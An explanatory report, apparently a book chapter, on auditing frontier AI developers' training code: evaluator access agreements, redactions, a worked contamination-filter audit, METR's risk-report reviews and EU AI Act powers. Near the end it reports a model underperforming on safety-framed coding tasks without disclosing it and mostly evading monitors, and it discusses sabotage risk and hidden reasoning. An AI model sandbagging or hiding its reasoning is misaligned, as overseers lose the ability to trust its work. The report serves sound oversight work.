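| Scope | OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents | Four claims about models subverting their developers | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| People and time | One researcher each for three weeks | Six people for four months | Six people, announced in October 2026 |
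| Code and records | Internal code and documentation | Relevant code and data, checkpoints, and RL runs with reasoning and rewards | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague |
| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
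| Source | CNA | thezvi, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* | Reuters, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* |

Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An auditor will often find it hard to tell which of these reasons is behind a refusal, so each refusal should come with a written explanation.

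METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network). Clubic reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also requires the six METR researchers to work separately from their colleagues, so even METR staff who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

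A reviewer can check a data filter, a grader or an evaluation harness without knowing the model's architecture. But the architecture would matter if a developer changed it so that the model did more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitoring the chain of thought would then reveal less. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams, so how much training code METR can read presumably depends on how much those teams can read.

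Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting company, before the terms were settled. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic intends embedded evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, but it acknowledged that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for evaluators, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. A partnership on this scale will need clear financial disclosures to meet the independence requirement.

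### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI backed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still the case on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that position.

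The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. A strict ban could cause problems for METR, which has agreements with both companies. Observers could also make employees less willing to speak openly. METR has proposed private interviews with employees, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and the limits of its access.

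Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that the account of attempts to control publications did not accurately describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they build a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made. In the pilot that ended in August, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

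Deciding what to redact is hard because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

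Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are more serious because, as METR noted, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

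Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable for details of how to speed up training, but it could also apply to nearly anything an auditor would want to publish about a training pipeline.

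Redactions caused less trouble in an earlier METR exercise on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence about how fast a company's research is moving is commercially valuable. In a code review, a developer could probably let an auditor describe a data filter in detail, but would be more protective of its rewards.

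When a company redacts a report, an outside reviewer can still check whether the redactions are fair. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, reading the full text and assessing the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report while the public gets a redacted one. An auditor could also publish a hash of the full report, so that a regulator who obtains it later can confirm that nobody has changed it.

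### The criticism that OpenAI's access is not employee-like

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its programme in November, many safety researchers said it fell far short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

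OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

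For a code review, access to source code and run logs matters more than access to staff chat messages, but those messages may be the only record of why somebody switched off a check or dismissed a warning. Talking to staff can also alert an auditor to a part of the pipeline that nobody thought to include in the audit's scope.

Apollo's agreement also lets it publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The requirement for confirmation or independent evidence resembles the accountants' rule that oral explanation alone is not enough, and code access makes it less restrictive. For example, if an engineer mentions that a filter was off for a week in March, Apollo could look for the setting in that week's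 run records, provided its access covers them.

### Whether more queries and computing power can replace access

Auditors who cannot get deeper access might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested when this works by simulating auditors. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about a model. They varied three things:

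- how far the probe could see into the model, from its final output, through the probabilities behind it, to the activity of its inner layers
- the number of queries
- the size of the probe, as a measure of computing power

They then looked for combinations of access and query count that gave equally good audits. If a probe with less access and more queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can use extra queries in place of extra access, or the reverse.

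| Audit question | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power |
| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the model's early layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first inner layer that the auditor could see, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

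More queries make an auditor's fairness estimate more precise, just as more tasks make an evaluation score more precise. If a model approves about half the people in each of two groups, an auditor who compares 50 people per group will typically misestimate the difference in approval rates by about 10 percentage points. With two people per group, the typical error is 50 points.

Extra queries help less when the developer swaps responses, because each reported response is a real output of the model and looks normal on its own. The early layers probably help because their activity still resembles the input, so the auditor can notice that the activity doesn't match the question. In the lie detection task, seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data, but using a larger probe did.

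The exchange rates may not carry over to real audits. Most of the models were tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and the largest probe had 200,000 weights. Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. Measuring the exchange rate also requires every level of access to the models, which an auditor negotiating with a frontier developer does not have.

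Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to code or documentation, though they say others could add documentation and logs to the method. Their study therefore cannot show how many queries would make up for not seeing the training code, and for some claims no number may be enough. A model's replies would not reliably reveal whether its developer filtered out opted-out pages or let a grader read the reasoning. For those claims, an auditor who cannot see the code or the run records would have to rely on the developer's answers.

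### Terms to settle before a review begins

The developer and the auditor should agree on these terms in writing before the auditor sees any code:

1. **Claims:** List the claims under review, and let the auditor add one if something unexpected turns up.
2. **Coverage:** Name the code, models, runs and dates that the auditor can see. Include a list of all runs, so the auditor can ask about those that are out of scope.
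3. **Use of the code:** State whether the auditor can search and run the code or only read it, and who provides the computing power.
4. **Exclusions:** List what is off limits and why. Name someone who can grant exceptions, with a deadline for replies.
5. **Staff:** Agree on whom the auditor can interview, whether a colleague or manager will be present, and whether employees can approach the auditor themselves.
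6. **Oral information:** Decide how the auditor can use what staff say, and what happens if the developer refuses to confirm it.
7. **Devices and notes:** Settle where the auditor keeps notes, what may leave the building, and who can see the logs of the auditor's activity.
8. **Redactions:** Define the permitted categories narrowly and set a time limit for requests. An unfavourable finding should never be a reason. The auditor should be free to disclose that redactions exist and how they affect the conclusions.
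9. **The full report:** Name the people who will receive the unredacted version, such as the board or a regulator.
10. **Urgent findings:** Agree on whom the auditor tells about a serious flaw during the review, and how long the developer has to fix it before publication.
11. **Conflicts of interest:** Disclose payments, shares and work for rival developers, and set a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer.
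12. **The end of the review:** Set the dates when accounts close and the auditor deletes or returns material, and state whether the auditor can come back to check the repairs.

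## Carrying out the review

Once the two sides have agreed on access, the auditor has a fixed number of hours and far more code than anyone could read in them. The work usually goes best in this order:

1. State the claim in words that evidence could contradict.
2. List the code, data and runs that the claim depends on, back to the random weights that training started from.
3. Rank the items on that list by how badly a mistake in each would damage the claim, and by how easily people could have overlooked it.
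4. Read the highest-ranked code.
5. Run it on inputs for which the auditor already knows the right result.
6. Question the people who wrote it about anything that reading and running left open.
7. Write up what the auditor checked, what turned up, and what nobody checked.

Reviewers rarely complete the steps in sequence. An engineer's answer at step 6 may reveal a run that was missing from the list at step 2, and the reviewers then have to repeat some of the work.

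### A worked claim: "the model was not trained on the test questions"

Developers state or imply this claim whenever they publish a test score. Even stating it precisely takes some effort, because the auditor and the developer must decide whether it covers translated questions, or worked solutions posted without the question. Suppose they agree on this wording: no text containing a question from a particular 1,000-question test, word for word or lightly reworded, was used at any stage of the released model's training.

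That wording leaves out one way to inflate a score. A team can train several models on clean data and release whichever does best on the test. The auditor should either ask the developer to widen the claim or mention the gap in the write-up.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list of training data is complete | Run records that lead from the released weights back to the random starting weights, with a hash for each dataset | A run that nobody recorded, or training text from another model that had seen the test |
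| The filter recognises test questions | The filter's code, and a trial on a copy of the data with test questions planted in it | Kinds of rewording that the auditor did not try |
| Every data source went through the filter | The number of documents the filter removed from each source, and the auditor's own search of the final token files | The search may share the filter's blind spots |
| No RL task reuses a test question | A comparison of the task lists with the test, including tasks from outside suppliers | Suppliers may not know where their tasks came from |
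| The published score belongs to the model from these runs | The same weights hash in the training record and the evaluation record | Changes to the weights between the test and the release |
| The model does not behave as if it had seen the test | Its score on newly written questions of the same kind, and its attempts to finish test questions from their opening words | A model can learn from a question without being able to recite it |

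The first two rows deserve the most time because a mistake in either could let in hundreds of questions unnoticed, whereas a mismatched hash takes seconds to find.

Suppose the developer's filter looks like this:

```
def ngrams(words, n):
    return {tuple(words[i:i+n]) for i in range(len(words) - n + 1)}

def overlaps(doc, questions, n=13):
    seen = ngrams(doc.words, n)
    return any(seen & ngrams(q.words, n) for q in questions)
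```

The filter drops any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. This rule is sensible for long questions, but it misses any question shorter than 13 words. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" has six words, so `ngrams` returns an empty set and a document containing the question always passes, with no warning from the program.

A careful reader may spot this at step 4, but step 5 should expose it even if they don't. The auditor plants 300 questions in a copy of the data: 100 long, 100 short, and 100 long but reworded. The filter removes all of the unchanged long questions, none of the short ones, and perhaps a dozen of the reworded ones.

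At step 6 the auditor asks why. The team may have known and decided that removing short questions would also remove too much harmless text, because they appear on so many ordinary quiz pages. That would be reasonable, but the claim would still be unsupported for every question under 13 words. If there are 180 of those, the auditor can score them separately. A model that gets 90 percent of the short questions and 70 percent of the others scores 73.6 percent overall. The gap might mean that the model has seen the short questions, or only that short questions are easier, so the auditor would also need the model's score on new short questions.

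### Why nobody reads all of it

Software engineers have measured how fast people can read code carefully. At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan developed formal code inspections, in which each inspector prepared by studying the code at about 125 lines an hour. SmartBear, which sells review software, later studied reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually caught fewer defects than average.

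```
500,000 lines / 125 lines per hour = 4,000 hours
500,000 lines / 450 lines per hour = about 1,100 hours
```

At Fagan's rate of 125 lines an hour, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read a codebase of 500,000 lines, and 64 hours to read even nanochat's 8,000. The faster figure is a maximum rather than a target. Both rates come from ordinary software, and the readers usually knew the project, so a stranger reading distributed training code would probably be slower. These estimates also leave out PyTorch and the other libraries that the code relies on.

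If the two outside researchers in OpenAI's three-week pilot had done nothing but read code for 40 hours a week, they would have covered about 30,000 lines between them. The six METR researchers now inside Anthropic have more time, but they also have much more than code to review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that "something goes unreviewed". Krell's company works in the same market, but the reading estimate above supports his point.

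Ranking makes the job feasible. For the claim about test questions, the relevant code might be the filter (300 lines), the code that lists and loads data sources (2,000), the code that assembles RL tasks (3,000) and the code that ties scores to models (700). That is 6,000 lines, or 48 hours of reading. But those lines are only 1.2 percent of the codebase, and auditors choose them using a map that the developer probably drew. If the map leaves out a second data loader, auditors could read the first one carefully and still miss test questions that come in through the second.

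An auditor can guard against omissions from the file list by setting aside perhaps a tenth of the review time for files picked at random from outside it. The auditor only needs to read these files closely enough to check whether any of them could feed data into training. Where the access terms permit it, a better check is to log every file that a real run opens and compare the log with the list.

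### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could then fine-tune. It tested whether a malicious actor could train the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level defined in its Preparedness Framework, in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI tried the malicious fine-tuning itself and asked outside groups, including METR, to review its methods.

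OpenAI chose a review of methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such experiments, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In Redwood's later review of graded reasoning, outsiders also judged an investigation they had not run.

METR and the other reviewers first received an early draft of the paper on the experiments, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and test transcripts. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, an earlier model, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b that the reviewers' advice would shape. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. METR does not list the training code among the materials, so its reviewers could judge the design of the experiments but could do little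 to check that the code followed it.

The scope was deliberately narrow. A recommendation counted only if it concerned drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or adding tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

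METR made 17 recommendations: seven on drawing out capabilities, six on additional tests, one on mitigations and three requests for information. It marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols | Corrected the test and reran all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which its o3 model had inserted errors |
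| Plot how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computation per answer | Published such a plot for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined them in the paper |
| Report how often the model refuses, before and after the fine-tuning | Published graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing, with details of that training |
| Give clear criteria for classifying a model as High | Published none |

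Despite its small size, ProtocolQA could have decided how OpenAI classified a later model. The o3 model, which OpenAI considered close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations but not on ProtocolQA. The earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, which made models look more dangerous than they were. That is safer than underestimating the danger, but a reviewer should still want the error fixed because the score could determine a model's classification.

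OpenAI stated in the gpt-oss documentation that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, perhaps because it classed the request for criteria as only partly addressed. METR's count is generous in places, since it includes the plots, which OpenAI supplied for only one evaluation.

The missing criteria are the most serious gap, because an outsider can't check whether a model stayed below a threshold without knowing the threshold. OpenAI first said that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR proposed that developers show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that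 uses them. A developer worried about secrecy could at least send a reviewer a hash of the document that sets out its thresholds in advance, and reveal the text later.

OpenAI also asked for one edit. METR's draft had compared the published paper with the paper's earlier draft when discussing the thresholds, and OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison, disclosed the edit and its subject, and states that the review process did not change its conclusions. But the removed passage concerned the question OpenAI had been least forthcoming about, and readers can't see how the paper's wording changed. OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Reviewers who record changes between versions need the right to disclose them.

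### Questions that made the developer look again

Step 6 can produce evidence that reading would not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe.

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions its conclusion would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that training had not directly penalised chains of thought that mentioned scheming or reward hacking. The last few were broad, such as the assumption that Anthropic's researchers knew of nothing else essential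 that METR hadn't heard about. With such a checklist, a company that withholds relevant information has to make a false statement, which most companies will try harder to avoid than an omission.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. As a separate check, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound and would work as well for questions about code.

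The most useful answer was one that Anthropic later changed. Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This exchange helped bring the earliest of Anthropic's chain-of-thought leaks to light. Nobody seems to have checked the first answer until METR asked what it was based on, so an auditor should ask for the evidence behind reassuring answers as well as worrying ones.

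METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it used to train Opus 4 than its predecessor. Because Anthropic kept revising its report in response to the review, the published documents show fewer problems than the review found. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, a few of them new. An auditor should keep the earlier lists, since they show which parts of the developer's first account were weak.

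### Marking what rests on private evidence

The public can't check a conclusion that depends on material only the auditor saw, but the auditor can at least identify such conclusions. METR has marked them in different ways in its reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports.

The 2025 review noted private evidence in the sentence that used it. For example, it argued that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing them down, particularly if training had discouraged such reasoning, which had happened to a limited extent according to Anthropic's non-public answers. It also identified the only redactions that mattered to its judgement, which covered the estimates of computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

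METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, uses the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for objections that were resolved by information Anthropic shared privately. It also notes where such information reduced an objection from significant to minor. One such case concerned a scan of RL environments for incentives to seek power. Anthropic privately shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments. Its staff had looked over those by hand, and they seemed no more worrying than the rest. Readers can therefore see that METR's confidence rests partly on a check that Anthropic described and METR did not repeat.

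Anthropic also told METR privately that its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Code auditors should likewise treat a silent bug in an evaluation harness as evidence about the team's habits.

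If a report changes during a review, readers may not know which text each judgement applies to. METR (2026) addressed this by publishing two versions of the Opus 4.6 review, one for the report as of February 11 and one for the text it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later text.

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models could automate research. METR's own evaluations, and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, led it to agree that the risk from the model was very low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one, a tiny error that a reviewer could find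 only by comparing the summary with the responses.

By autumn, the reviews opened with a statement of scope. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR had much deeper access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and promised that the review described every redaction important to its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

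That review also shows why it helps to compare a private document with its public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public text described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

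The same kind of marking would suit a code review. For the claim about test questions, a write-up might include these entries:

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The filter cannot match questions shorter than 13 words | Private code that the auditor read and ran |
| Every listed data source went through the filter | Private run records, which the auditor compared with a sample of the data |
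| The RL suppliers did not copy test questions | A supplier's written statement, which nobody has checked |
| The model scores about the same on new questions | A test that anyone can repeat on the released model |
| No unrecorded run contributed to the weights | The developer's word |

Without the second column, all five findings would look equally solid.

### How many mismatches AI tools find

An AI tool can read 500,000 lines far faster than a person, so auditors will want to give it the files that the ranking leaves out. It is less clear how much the tool would catch. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested language models on a task close to the auditor's, giving them a scientific paper and its code and asking for every point where the code departs from the method the paper describes.

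The dataset has 635 mismatches between papers and their code. People found 92 of them, either in complaints about public code or while trying to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering real code. In one of the real cases, the paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned numbers, while the code first squeezes both numbers into the range 0 to 1. The dataset excludes ordinary bugs and settings that a user could change, so the averaging error in gradient accumulation would probably not have qualified.

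They tested 22 models. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7 percent of the real mismatches, or 43 of 92. GPT-5 found 70.0 percent of the artificial ones, but it had written those itself. Newer models would presumably do better, though the study gives reasons to expect worse results on a developer's private code:

- Performance fell as the input grew longer. The typical paper and its code came to about 57,000 tokens. At ten tokens a line, 500,000 lines are 5 million tokens, almost 90 times as much.
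- Most models did worst on the newest papers, probably because older papers and their code had been in their training data. Private code is new to any outside model.
- The hardest mismatches to find were steps in the code that the paper did not mention. A paper tells the reader what to look for in the code, but nothing points to an addition. An undisclosed data source would be exactly this kind of mismatch.

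When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the models only the code, without the paper, the share of real mismatches the models found fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or nearly half. The models needed a statement of intent to compare the code against, as did the design reviewers who never saw the agreed decisions.

False alarms were less of a problem. For 20 of the papers, the researchers checked what three models had reported and pooled everything genuine with the mismatches they already knew of, 129 in all:

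| Model | Share of its reports that were correct | Share of the 129 it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the pool excludes any mismatch that all three models and the earlier human readers missed. Wang and colleagues' tool caught two-thirds of the known faults in one benchmark, which is a narrower task.

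With rates like these, an AI tool is good at finding things and poor at clearing code. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a pipeline departs from its description in some particular way. A tool that catches such departures 46.7 percent of the time finds nothing. If people have weeded out the false alarms, the chance that the departure is there is now:

```
0.3 × 0.533 / (0.3 × 0.533 + 0.7) = 0.19
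```

The clean result lowered the auditor's estimate from 30 percent to 19. Running the same tool again would lower it by less, because the tool would tend to miss the same things.

An AI search can also miss a whole group of records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search for tests with an open internet connection missed the fourth incident. The company used AI agents for that search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose its findings quickly.

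### Code that AI systems write and check

AI models also write a growing share of the code under review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures measure work done rather than lines written, and they come from informal polls and interviews. METR has warned that people answer such questions poorly.

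Even a fraction of that gain would produce more code than one person could read. If a team used to add 100,000 lines a year, reading them carefully would take 800 hours. If it now adds three times as much, an auditor needs 2,400 hours a year to keep up, which is more than one person's full-time work. Ranking becomes more important, and so does deleting code that nobody uses, because AI makes extra code easy to write but not to review.

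The change to step 6 is more awkward. An auditor who finds the 13-word rule can normally ask the engineer why they chose it. If an AI agent wrote the filter, the engineer who requested it may never have noticed the number. The auditor could ask the model, but a fresh copy has no memory of the original session. It would read the code and offer a plausible reason, no better than the after-the-fact descriptions that language models write from code.

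The session record is the nearest substitute for the author's memory. It should include the engineer's instructions, the model and version, the agent's log, and the tests the agent ran, and developers should keep it with the commit, as they keep the settings with a run. Like the accountants' papers, it should also name a person who reviewed the change and can answer for it. An auditor could reasonably treat safety-relevant code without a named human reviewer as unreviewed, however good it looks.

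Using AI to check AI-written code saves time but gives up some independence. GPT-5 did disproportionately well on the mismatches it had planted, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that the model they used to judge the answers favoured its own answers. A model that makes a certain mistake when writing code may also tend to accept it when reviewing code. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer. If the code can't leave the company, the auditor can run an open-weight model on the company's machines.

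The reviewing model may also perform below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

As a safeguard, the auditor can plant known faults among the real files and count how many the tool reports. The planted faults should resemble the ones the auditor fears, such as a data source that bypasses the filter, and the instructions should not hint at which files contain them. If the tool finds 18 of 20, the absence of reports on the remaining files is some evidence that they have no similar faults. If it finds nine, the auditor knows roughly how much to discount its results and which files a person still has to read.

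## What laws and commitments require developers to show

In most outside reviews of 2025 and 2026, the auditors saw what the developer had agreed to show them. Laws can give regulators or auditors a right to see material without the developer's consent. The usefulness of that right depends on what the developer must write down, who may see it, whether the right covers source code, and what happens if the developer refuses.

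### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market its provider.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale. An annex lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods and data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. These items resemble the design documents and decision logs that help an outsider judge code, but they do not include the code.

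National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can see this documentation and the training, validation and testing data. Article 74 also lets them see the source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- They have exhausted the checks they can do with the data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

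Suppose a provider states that its hiring software ignores applicants' ages. An authority would start by reviewing the documentation and training data and running tests. If the tests showed that the software favoured younger applicants, the authority could ask for the code and might find that it estimates age from graduation dates.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act covers the source code "of the high-risk AI system". A provider could argue that the training pipeline is not part of the system it sells, so an authority might have to contest that argument to get the training code.

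The Act sets no specific fine for withholding code. A provider that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Misleading an authority can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so providers should confirm the date for their category.

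### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document the training process, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", which should cover RL rewards at least in outline. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

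Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model through technical means "including source code".

If a developer claimed that no grader read its model's chain of thought, the AI Office could ask how the developer knew and, if the answer was inadequate, send experts to check. A developer that refuses either request, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

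Article 92 has the same weakness as Article 74, because the Act does not define "source code" or mention training code separately. The experts would also work for the Commission, so the public might never learn what they found.

### Outside evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models unless a model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. They are also exempt if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find no suitable evaluator.

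The code also covers the resources evaluation teams need, such as enough time, computing power and access to the model. As appropriate, this access can include the model's internal activity, its chains of thought, and versions with few safeguards. Teams may also need information such as training data and past test results. These provisions set a demanding standard for testing a model, but they do not give outside evaluators a right to read the training code.

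A developer that doesn't sign, or signs and then falls short, must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can still use Articles 91 and 92.

### California and New York

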